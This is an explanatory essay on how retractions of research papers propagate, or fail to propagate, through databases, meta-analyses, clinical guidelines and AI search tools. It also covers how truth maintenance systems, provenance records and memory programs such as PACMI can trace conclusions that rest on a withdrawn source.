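Databases and search services copy retraction status from sources like these, but *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) points out that the results are uneven. Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*, looked up 12 retracted trial reports in July 2019. PubMed, the main free index of medical papers, had marked nine of them as retracted, and the Ovid version of Medline had marked only seven of those nine. One of the three that PubMed missed had been retracted almost two years earlier. More recent figures are better, at least for OpenAlex, a free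 index of research. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of papers retracted at least two years before, and OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 it contained.

Researchers can also learn of a retraction from their reference manager, the program in which they store papers they plan to cite. One such program, Zotero, has used Retraction Watch's data to warn users about retracted papers since 2019. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on Zotero's forum, describes a paper that its publisher marked as retracted on Crossref in December 2025 but that Zotero still had not flagged at the end of March 2026. The user who wrote the post suspected that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch list, which had apparently not picked up the publisher's entry. This is one report about one paper, but it shows how researchers can miss a retraction recorded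 in one database when their software checks another.

Readers are the last step in acting on a retraction, and probably the least reliable. In Gracia's sample, 53% of the retracted papers had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations. Citing a retracted paper is harmless if the author says it was retracted, but few do. Bakker (2025) reports in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that about 5% of such citations acknowledge the retraction. Avenell and colleagues found a somewhat higher share, with six of 40 publications discounting the retracted trials because of misconduct.

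Estimates of how much a retraction reduces citations vary. *Beyond retractions*, a letter to the BMJ, reports a decline of only 6.9% a year. Avenell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which citations of randomised trials fell by 46% in the first year after retraction. Part of the difference may come from the types of papers studied, since people who write about trials have more reason to check for retractions.

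### What the NISO standard asks for

The US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) tried to repair several of these breaks in June 2024. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) asks publishers to:

- put "RETRACTED:" in front of the paper's title, in English whatever the paper's language, and with the colon, because an article called "Retracted Teeth" may be perfectly sound;
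- watermark the PDF and print the date of retraction on its first page;
- make the retraction notice free to read and link the notice and the paper in both directions;
- send the new status, in a form that software can read, to the databases and archives that received the original paper.

Databases and websites that receive this information should store it, display it prominently and pass it on. The recommendations are voluntary, and they don't cover the decision to retract.

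Under the NISO standard, the publisher should also inform, "where appropriate and feasible", the people responsible for works that rely heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. This request matters most for conclusions, but the people informed decide how to respond. NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not know where related content is hosted, and the standard doesn't make anyone responsible for confirming that a meta-analysis was rerun.

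Publishers are advised, but not required, to give the reason for a retraction, and they may need an institution's consent before mentioning a finding of misconduct. This limits how far software can automate the response, because the word "retracted" alone doesn't distinguish a trial with invented patients from one that a journal printed twice.

### How one trial can carry a conclusion

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. In the simplest version, called fixed-effect, each trial i has a result yᵢ with a standard error SEᵢ, and more precise trials receive more weight:

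pooled result = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ².

The standard error of the pooled result is 1/√Σwᵢ. Here are three invented trials of a drug meant to prevent fractures. The results are log odds ratios, so a negative number means lower odds of fracture with the drug and zero means no effect.

| Trial | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | 0.20 | 25 | 44% |
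| B | −0.05 | 0.25 | 16 | 28% |
| C | +0.05 | 0.25 | 16 | 28% |

The weighted sum is −15 − 0.8 + 0.8 = −15, and the weights add up to 57, so the pooled result is −15/57 = −0.26, with a standard error of 0.13. This corresponds to 23% lower odds of a fracture, with a p-value of about 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A review would probably report that the drug works.

Then the journal retracts trial A. The remaining trials cancel out, leaving a pooled result of 0 with a standard error of 0.18. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, which was 0.59 to just under 1, is now 0.71 to 1.41, so the data are consistent with the drug helping, having no effect or causing harm. The retraction removes the reason for believing that the drug works, but it doesn't show that the drug fails.

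A careful reader might have doubted the first result anyway, because trial A's findings conflict with those of the other two. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the same three trials. So the choice of method can hide how much a conclusion depends on one source.

### The VITALITY study

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, carried out this exercise on a large scale. The study, known as VITALITY, proceeded in four steps:

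1. The researchers searched the Retraction Watch database up to November 2024 and found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in humans.
2. They followed more than 82,000 citations of these trials and identified 847 systematic reviews that had included data from at least one of them in a meta-analysis.
3. They recalculated the meta-analyses from the published data. They could reproduce the original result for 3,902, from 807 of the reviews, and then ran each of these again without the retracted trials.
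4. They searched for clinical guidelines that had used the reviews whose conclusions changed most.

Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, changed its statistical significance in 16.0%, and did both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages come from a statistical model that accounts for some trials and reviews contributing many meta-analyses, so they differ from the raw shares. For example, the raw share in which both direction and significance changed was 5.6% (218 of 3,902).

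The odds of a reversal in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. Reversals were also more common for harms than for benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

The 16% measures how often conclusions depended on retracted trials, which is not quite the same as how often bad data distorted them. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can push a p-value across 0.05, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. In their analysis, removing trials retracted for data problems changed significance in 15.7% of the meta-analyses, and removing those retracted only for other reasons, such as plagiarism or authorship disputes, changed it in 16.0%. If a retracted trial's data are sound, it may be right to keep the numbers and explain why.

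The 218 meta-analyses in which both direction and significance changed came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. The researchers also counted a meta-analysis as changing in both ways if every trial in it had been retracted, since no evidence remained. There were 205 of these among the 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, so they may account for most of the 218. The 218 exclude results that only lost their significance, so the invented fracture drug would be in the 16%, but no guideline that recommended it would be among the 157.

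A guideline that uses a distorted review can still make a correct recommendation. One review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, nausea was 36% more common with droperidol. The three trials left after retractions showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use this result. But it described the safety of such drugs as "well established" from a huge amount of data. All eight of the review's trials on dizziness with droperidol had been retracted, leaving no evidence on that side effect.

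In another case, including the retracted trial had hidden a difference between two drugs. A 2019 guideline on infertility advised against offering aromatase inhibitors such as letrozole on their own, because they had no benefit over an older drug, clomiphene. The review behind it had found no clear difference in the number of mature follicles. Without the retracted trial, letrozole produced 0.2 more on average. That doesn't show that more patients would become pregnant, but it was relevant to the guideline's advice.

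Better checking before publication would have prevented only part of this. In 324 of the 847 reviews (38%), a journal had already retracted at least one of the trials when the review appeared, and a search of the Retraction Watch database might have caught the problem. In the other 62%, the retraction came later, so only someone returning to the finished review could have caught it.

Retractions also take a long time. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of 22 months from the first report of a concern to a journal's first correction. The Bennett Institute's *Retracted RCTs and clinical guidelines* (2019) describes a World Health Organization recommendation, based on 15 trials, to give surgical patients high concentrations of oxygen to prevent infection. Two of the trials were by Mario Schietroma. Journals had retracted five of his papers, but other researchers examined 40 papers from his group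 and found problems with the data in 38, so a reviewer who removed only the retracted papers would have kept most of the suspect ones.

### Who goes back to correct the conclusion?

Between 1997 and 2011, a Japanese research group published 12 reports of trials on preventing hip fractures in older patients. Journals later retracted all 12 for research misconduct. Avenell and colleagues found that 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials had cited at least one of the reports by August 2016. (These are not the 68 reviews in VITALITY.) Avenell's team judged that the findings of 13 of the reviews and guidelines would probably change without the 12 reports, and that the effect on another eight was unclear.

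In November 2018, Avenell and colleagues looked for any correction, update or notice. Only one of the 68 publications appeared to have been reassessed, although six of the trial reports had been retracted for more than two years. The researchers did not ask the publications' authors, so some may have rechecked their work, found nothing to change and said nothing. Avenell and colleagues argue that authors should publish a note in that case too, because readers otherwise can't tell whether anyone rechecked the conclusion.

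The exception was a 2006 meta-analysis of vitamin K, whose history closely resembles the invented example. With all its trials, the odds ratio for hip fractures was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). Without three trials from the Japanese group, it was 0.30 (0.05 to 1.74). The best estimate hardly changed, but the evidence became too weak to support any conclusion. The meta-analysis had included this second calculation in 2006, to test how much the result depended on a single centre. Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guidelines nevertheless cited only the main result, and it was their only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures. The corrected article appeared in 2018.

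The retracted reports also affected research that never used their numbers. Eight later trials cited them as part of their justification, including one that gave 2,919 people B vitamins or a placebo for two years and found no effect on fractures. Avenell and colleagues found no trials by other groups of bisphosphonates, a common class of bone drugs, in patients with stroke, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. The false reports may have persuaded other researchers that the question was settled, and if so, recalculating a meta-analysis can't make up for the missing trials.

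### What language models know about retractions

Training data include many retracted papers, usually without the retraction notice. Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200. In a sample of 145, the collection did not mention the retraction for 79%. Gracia's matching rule missed its accuracy target in a first check, but 145 of 150 further matches were correct. Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, so the 79% is less certain than the count of 12,200.

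A model trained on such text could still learn about a famous retraction from news reports. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, tested this with 217 papers that had drawn a lot of attention online and were retracted or otherwise in doubt. For each paper, they gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and most papers received high ratings.

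Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the researchers deliberately did not ask about retraction because an ordinary user wouldn't. The test therefore shows that the model didn't mention retractions unprompted, but not whether it had that information. Journals had retracted only 173 of the 217 papers in the test. In a follow-up, the researchers asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true. The model called them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false in 1% of cases.

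A second study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), directly tested whether three open models without web access could identify 161 of the same well-known papers as retracted. All had been retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of them (18%), Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%). All three identified the same 14 papers, while independent guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the models had evidently learned something about a few cases. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, their explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, a reason that does not appear in the journal's notice.

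The models also judged 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, and they rarely called one retracted by mistake. Given the full text, they made this mistake 55 times, 40 by GPT OSS and 15 by Gemma. Almost half the answers were missing or in a format the analysis couldn't use, so the error rate is 0.11% of about 49,000 usable answers from the three models combined. Given only the title and abstract, they made the mistake 28 times, a rate of 0.06%.

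Even a false-alarm rate this low matters when retractions are rare. In a library of 10,000 papers, 20 of them retracted, one of these models working at the average rates for titles and abstracts would find three of the 20, miss 17 and raise about six false alarms, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. It would probably do worse with obscure papers, since Thelwall chose famous ones to give the models the best chance.

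The false-alarm rate also depends on which sound papers are in the test. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, including 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions, and 50 of his papers that still stand. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact ones. They wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of papers by other authors called J. Boldt, so they seem to have judged partly by the author's name.

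### AI tools that can search

Access to the web or to a database of papers has only partly solved the problem, even though retractions are public. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five that had been retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether it had been retracted and why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in an overview or list without a warning.

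| Tool and version | All five answers correct | Listed without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity (July 2025) | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus (July 2025) | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are designed for research, yet none of them got all five answers right for any paper. The left-hand column is a harsh measure, because one wrong answer was enough to fail a paper and phrases like "heavily criticised" counted as wrong. The right-hand column is closer to what would harm a user, and the research tools were among the worst there too. When the researchers repeated each question, Consensus's answer received a different score about a quarter of the time.

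An earlier test by MIT Technology Review suggests that the cause was partly missing data. In June 2025, the magazine asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and cited only five in a later test.

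A model's low use of retracted papers can also reflect a weakness. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the specific paper behind each question. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it didn't find them, in which case it would miss sound ones too.

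All the tools in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Today's assistants search more often and more thoroughly, so the scores are a poor guide to how often they now repeat retracted findings. The tests still show which designs failed and why, and improving the model doesn't remove those causes.

### Should a search tool hide retracted papers or label them?

Once developers have the data, their two main options are to remove retracted papers from the search results or to keep them and add a warning. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares tools that do each, using two papers from 2020. He probably ran the tests in 2025, judging by the models he used.

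The first paper was a *Nature Communications* study of mentorship whose retraction caused wide debate. Scopus AI left it out of its answers. Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the "deep research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity generally found it and mentioned the retraction. Scite Assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised it without mentioning the retraction.

The second paper's retraction got one post on Retraction Watch and no discussion in other articles. This time, Ai2 ScholarQA gave no warning, probably because it had relied on critical remarks in later papers. Undermind, which had failed on the first paper, passed because its copy of the record had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research modes found the Retraction Watch post. SciSpace and Scite Assistant rarely returned the paper, and Tay guesses that they rank retracted papers very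 low. Two papers and one tester are too few to rank the tools, but the results show that a tool that relies on publicity to detect retractions can miss one that got little.

Hiding retracted papers has a clear practical advantage over labelling them, since a model can't repeat a paper it never receives, while a label can get lost before it reaches the reader. Scite's ordinary search correctly marked the mentorship paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. The problem is worse with uploaded files. Tay gave OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary, and none of them warned him about the retraction.

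Labels looked far more reliable in other experiments. Thelwall's collection of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and the models recognised the retractions in eight of nine full-text tests. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When labels gave each version's date and marked the correction, the four larger models were right 99 to 100% of the time and the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time.

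The results probably differ because Thelwall and Gracia asked the models about a text's status, while Tay asked for a summary. A label seems to work when the task directs the model's attention to it. A tool that displays retracted papers should therefore use ordinary software to add the warning rather than rely on the model. The software can check each cited DOI against the Retraction Watch list and print the warning next to the citation, which is close to what Tay recommends. The same check would work for an uploaded PDF if the software can find its DOI.

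Hiding a retracted paper can mislead people who relied on it before the retraction. Suppose a doctor read about trial A last year and now asks whether the fracture drug works. A tool that hides trial A will correctly report two trials with no effect overall, but the doctor won't learn why the answer has changed and may assume that the tool missed a trial. A warning would explain the change and prompt the doctor to review last year's decisions. Someone rechecking an old conclusion therefore needs to see the retraction, even though hiding it suits someone new to the topic.

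Tay recommends hiding retracted papers by default, with an option to show them, clearly marked. A better default might be to exclude them as evidence but list them below the answer, with the reason and a link to the notice. That would keep retracted findings out of the summary without hiding that they existed. Papers under an expression of concern should stay in the results with a label, because the journal hasn't yet decided whether to retract them.

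Neither policy deals with reviews that included retracted trials. If a tool removes trial A but still finds the meta-analysis that included it, the model will read in an unretracted paper that the drug reduces fractures, with a p-value of 0.047. VITALITY found hundreds of such reviews, most of them uncorrected. To catch them, the tool would need a record of which trials each review included, and a list of retracted papers doesn't contain that.

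## How can a system find every conclusion that rests on a changed source?

A list of the trials in each review is a simple dependency record. A program can use it to find the reviews that pooled a retracted trial's data and, with more links of the same kind, the guidelines that cite those reviews. Following the links is easy, but deciding which conclusions no longer hold is harder because some have other support. The program also can't follow links that nobody recorded.

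### Truth maintenance systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers worked on this problem with programs called truth maintenance systems. A separate program, the problem solver, draws conclusions and passes each one to the truth maintenance system along with the statements it came from. The truth maintenance system stores these connections, called justifications, and uses them to work out which statements to believe. Despite its name, it doesn't check whether the statements are true.

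The mayor example needs one addition to show how this works. Suppose the city withdraws its notice about Baker, but a court has its own record of her oath of office, which doesn't give the date her term began. The system holds two sources, the notice (N) and the court record (R), and three conclusions:

- A, "Baker is mayor", follows from N alone and also from R alone.
- B, "Baker's term began on 1 March", follows only from N.
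- C, "Baker could sign contracts for the city on 15 March", needs both A and B.

Jon Doyle published the best-known early system in 1979. As de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, describes it, Doyle's program marks every statement as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). "Out" doesn't mean false, so it is close to the verdict "unverified". A statement is in if at least one of its justifications is valid, and the program picks one valid justification as its current support. Suppose it has picked N for conclusion A. When the city withdraws the notice, the program goes through these steps:

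1. It marks N as out and looks up the conclusions that used N, which are A and B.
2. A has lost its current support, but R is still in, so A stays in with R as its new support.
3. B has no other justification, so it goes out.
4. C needs B, so it goes out too.

Doyle's justifications can also include statements that must be out. This allows default rules such as "Adams is mayor unless a successor has taken office". Such a rule can give the wrong answer when a source is withdrawn. Without the court record, withdrawing N would leave the system with no known successor, and the rule would wrongly restore Adams as mayor. A safer rule would also require that no notice about a successor has been withdrawn.

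Johan de Kleer's system, published in 1986, treats "N stands" and "R stands" as assumptions and gives every conclusion a label, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. To compute the label of C, the program merges each set in A's label with each set in B's. Merging {N} with {N} gives {N}, and merging {R} with {N} gives {N, R}. The program deletes {N, R} because N alone is enough. It also deletes any set known to be contradictory.

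| Conclusion | Label | Label after N is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| A | {N}, {R} | {R} |
| B | {N} | empty |
| C | {N} | empty |

A conclusion loses its support when a source is withdrawn if every set in the conclusion's label contains that source. A program can therefore use the labels to list every conclusion that would be lost with N while N is still in place. Doyle's program holds only one set of beliefs at a time, so it would have to withdraw N to find those conclusions.

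Labels also show when sources only appear to be independent. Suppose the second source is a newspaper article instead of the court record, and the reporter relied on the notice. Conclusion A then has two justifications, but if someone recorded the link from the notice to the article, A's label contains only {N}.

The drawback is that labels can become very large, since n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible sets. De Kleer considers the method practical even for 1,000 assumptions, because in most problems the program only has to consider a tiny fraction of those sets. But a conclusion that needs ten claims, each with two independent sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets in its label, while Doyle's program would store 21 justifications. A large claim store would probably do better to save the justifications and compute labels only for its most important conclusions.

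Removing a justification from de Kleer's system is also slow, because it can force the program to recompute many labels. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that someone may later want to withdraw. In a claim record, the assumption could be "version 2 of the page supports the claim". The problem solver can then reject the assumption without removing the justification.

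A simpler program could fail when statements support each other in a circle. Suppose an encyclopedia and the city's website both state that Baker's term began on 1 March, and each cites the other. After the city withdraws the notice, each page's statement still appears justified by the other. Doyle's program avoids this by requiring a chain of support that doesn't lead back to the same statement. De Kleer's program needs no special check, because the two pages can only pass along sets of assumptions that came from elsewhere, and the only such set was {N}. Both methods fail if the record omits the citations and lists the two pages as separate sources.

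### The same idea in databases

Database researchers use "provenance" to mean information about where a result came from. Wang and colleagues compare truth maintenance with the way databases update saved query results. When someone changes a row in a source table, the database can use provenance to recalculate only the results that used that row. In the simplest version, it counts the ways of deriving each result. Conclusion A would start with a count of two and B with one, so deleting N would leave A with one and B with none. Counting doesn't work for circular support, because the counts for two results that derive each other never reach zero.

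A database query specifies which tables and operations produced its result, so the dependency record is complete without extra work. Most claim stores don't get this record automatically. When a person reads five reports and writes a conclusion, there is no record of which reports it rests on unless the person writes one. The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard vocabulary for such records, PROV-DM, in 2013, but it doesn't supply the links themselves.

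### When a shared assumption failed

Theoretical computer scientists do write down what their results depend on, and in October 2026 they lost one of their most widely used assumptions. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements or their negations to be true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. On 26 October, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes roughly

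2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. For large n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed multiple of n, so ETH is false. A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, is false too, because it implied ETH.

Researchers had used ETH to prove theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Those theorems are still true, but ETH was false all along, so they don't support the conclusion that the problem is hard, even where past work relied on it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false.

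Because the theorems name ETH, researchers could quickly find many of them and work out what still held. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that "hundreds if not thousands" of results are affected, and they list 19 groups of them with the old bound and a replacement. Not all the results were affected in the same way.

Some of the conclusions are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that the new algorithms also speed up every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT without increasing its size too much. One such problem is Independent Set, which asks for a large group of points in a network with no direct connections between them. ETH had implied that solving it takes exponential time in the number of points, but it doesn't. The paper reports no known effect on the problems in its own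 tables. Most of them require a connected solution, and the natural way to express this in 3-SAT uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of about n√log n · log log n, which is worse than n.

Many other conclusions survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH allows small improvements over exponential time but rules out any algorithm that takes 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on an input of length L, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are far slower than that. For the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a flat network, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n. SH rules out n^0.49 and n^0.499, but not √n/log n. A claim record therefore needs to store the exact bound, because "still holds" and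 "no longer holds" would both be wrong. Replacing ETH also took mathematical work, and for two of the 19 groups Brunner and colleagues used a different translation from 3-SAT than the old bound had used.

Other bounds had a second support, like conclusion A. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, re-derives them from another standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. It rules out any algorithm that, in F(k)·n^c steps, finds k points in a network that are all connected to each other, where F is any computable function and c doesn't depend on k. Many of the re-derived bounds follow from work published before ETH fell, and Molter proves seven more. The new bounds rarely match the old ones exactly, because most only cover algorithms whose speed-up begins at a computable input size. The two assumptions also weren't entirely separate, because ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1]. Anyone who believed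 FPT ≠ W[1] because of ETH now needs another reason.

Some conclusions are unverified, such as the old bound for k×k Clique, the problem of choosing one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all the chosen points are connected. ETH ruled out an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. SH gives a much weaker bound, but nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to beat the old bound in general. Molter reports that Stefan Szeider has proposed adopting the old bound as a new hypothesis.

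Even in this well-documented field, searching for an assumption by name would miss some relevant results and return irrelevant ones. A paper may build on a bound for another problem without mentioning that the bound depends on ETH. Researchers also use the same name for different assumptions, and Brunner and colleagues found at least three hypotheses called "Weak ETH". A dependency record should therefore link to an exact statement of the assumption. Theorems that need no unproved hypothesis avoid the problem, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make them more valuable. But it considers such theorems far beyond current techniques for general models of computation.

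A system that follows every link can also flag conclusions that still hold. A software engineer may have concluded from ETH that no fast program for large 3-SAT problems was likely to appear soon. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The system would be right to flag the engineer's conclusion, but a re-check would find that this algorithm changes nothing in practice.

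### What language models miss without links

If nobody has recorded which conclusions rest on which sources, a language model might still use general knowledge to work out what a change affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios. In each one, a user tells an assistant something and later mentions a change that makes it out of date, without saying so. The researchers placed both conversations in a history of up to 150,000 word fragments.

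Half the scenarios involve a direct change. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, one change affects something else, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Each scenario has three questions, for 1,200 in total. One asks directly whether the old information still holds. Another assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The last is an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute, that the assistant can handle well only if it accounts for the change. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers.

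| System | Direct change: asked directly | Direct change: false premise | Direct change: ordinary request | Indirect change: asked directly | Indirect change: false premise | Indirect change: ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 |

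Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the ordinary models, with 55.2% overall. All three models in the table did worse or no better on indirect changes, and they usually accepted a false premise, even about changes they could recognise when asked directly. These models date from early 2026, so current ones may do much better.

Adding a memory system did not reliably help. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, compares each new memory with the most similar old ones. The outdated memory was among the three most similar in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of those outdated memories as needing an update.

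CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, looks for affected memories when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It sorts memories into areas such as health and commuting, searches the areas that a change might affect, and uses a model to decide whether each old memory should stay active. This raised the overall score from 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises, and CUPMem still did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests.

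All of STALE's questions concern information that has stopped being valid. A system that distrusted every old memory could therefore do well on the direct questions, and the test would not show that it also rejected memories that were still valid. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has left Portland, although the user could be on holiday.

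### PACMI

PACMI, the memory program by Wang and colleagues, starts with the links already in place. Each link has a type. A "supports" link goes from evidence to a claim, and a "used by" link goes from a claim to a decision. In one example, a memory that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January supports a claim that it suits the trip, and the assistant used that claim in its decision to recommend the hotel. Then the assistant learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI responds as follows:

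1. It adds the new information and marks every older memory as active.
2. It ranks up to six older memories by similarity and asks a language model how each one relates to the new information. The possible answers include "duplicate", "update", "contradict" and "unrelated", and fixed rules then correct some of the model's choices.
3. It marks the memory about available rooms, which the new information updates, as superseded.
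4. It follows the links outward one step at a time, an order called breadth-first. A "supports" link changes the next record to "needs verification", and a "used by" link changes it to "historical only". The claim about the trip therefore needs verification, and the old decision becomes historical.
5. If several paths reach a record, it keeps the state furthest from active, in the order active, needs verification, historical only, superseded. Records that no path reaches stay active.

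PACMI keeps all its records, including superseded ones. For questions about the present, it ranks active records higher and superseded ones lower, and for questions about the past it favours the older records. It also checks whether a question assumes a superseded fact is still true, and if so gives the answering model both the old and the current fact.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best alternative made 29. The results support keeping old records. A method that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had erased the information needed to answer them.

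The benefit of following links is much less certain. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the step had no effect (p = 0.0574). The test gave the step little chance to matter because each case had only six old memories and PACMI showed the answering model five entries. These included the new information for 98.7% of questions, so the model could usually work out the consequences itself. With thousands of memories, it would see far fewer of the relevant ones, and the links might matter much more. Checking for false premises had a clearer effect. Without it, errors on the 100 questions with an outdated premise rose from 3 to 50.

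The experiment's main limit is that people supplied the links. PACMI received them with each case and the alternatives did not, so the results show what a program can do once it has a correct dependency record. Every case also had the same chain of two links, with no branches or second source.

That last limit hides a weakness in PACMI. Wang and colleagues describe it as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, but its rule for "supports" links doesn't check whether a conclusion has other support. If PACMI marked the mayor's notice as superseded, both A and B would need verification, although the court record still supports A. Doyle's 1979 program could tell such cases apart. PACMI could too if each record listed its justifications and the premises that each justification needs together.

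### What remains difficult

Under-invalidation leaves a conclusion active after it has lost its support, and over-invalidation downgrades one that should stand. Missing links can cause either error. If the record omits the link from N to B, the system wrongly leaves B active, and if it omits the link from R to A, the system wrongly downgrades A.

Extracting links from ordinary text is therefore the main obstacle. Authors cite papers as background, for a method or to disagree with them, and often leave out the sources that shaped their conclusions most. Errors also compound along a chain. If a program finds 90% of links and its misses are independent, it will reach a conclusion four links away only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). MemStrata's difficulty extracting single facts from messy text suggests that 90% is optimistic. Wang and colleagues propose a useful experiment comparing hand-made links,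 links extracted by a model, and links with errors added at known rates.

Over-invalidation can overwhelm the people who do the re-checking, though it may look like the safer mistake. If each conclusion supports five others, a change at the source would flag 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 conclusions within four steps. A better method is to re-check each conclusion before following its links, and to stop wherever one still holds. If half hold at every step, about 127 need checking. The drawback is that later conclusions remain unflagged while people check the earlier ones. For urgent cases, a system could put a temporary warning on all 780 and remove it as the checks come in.

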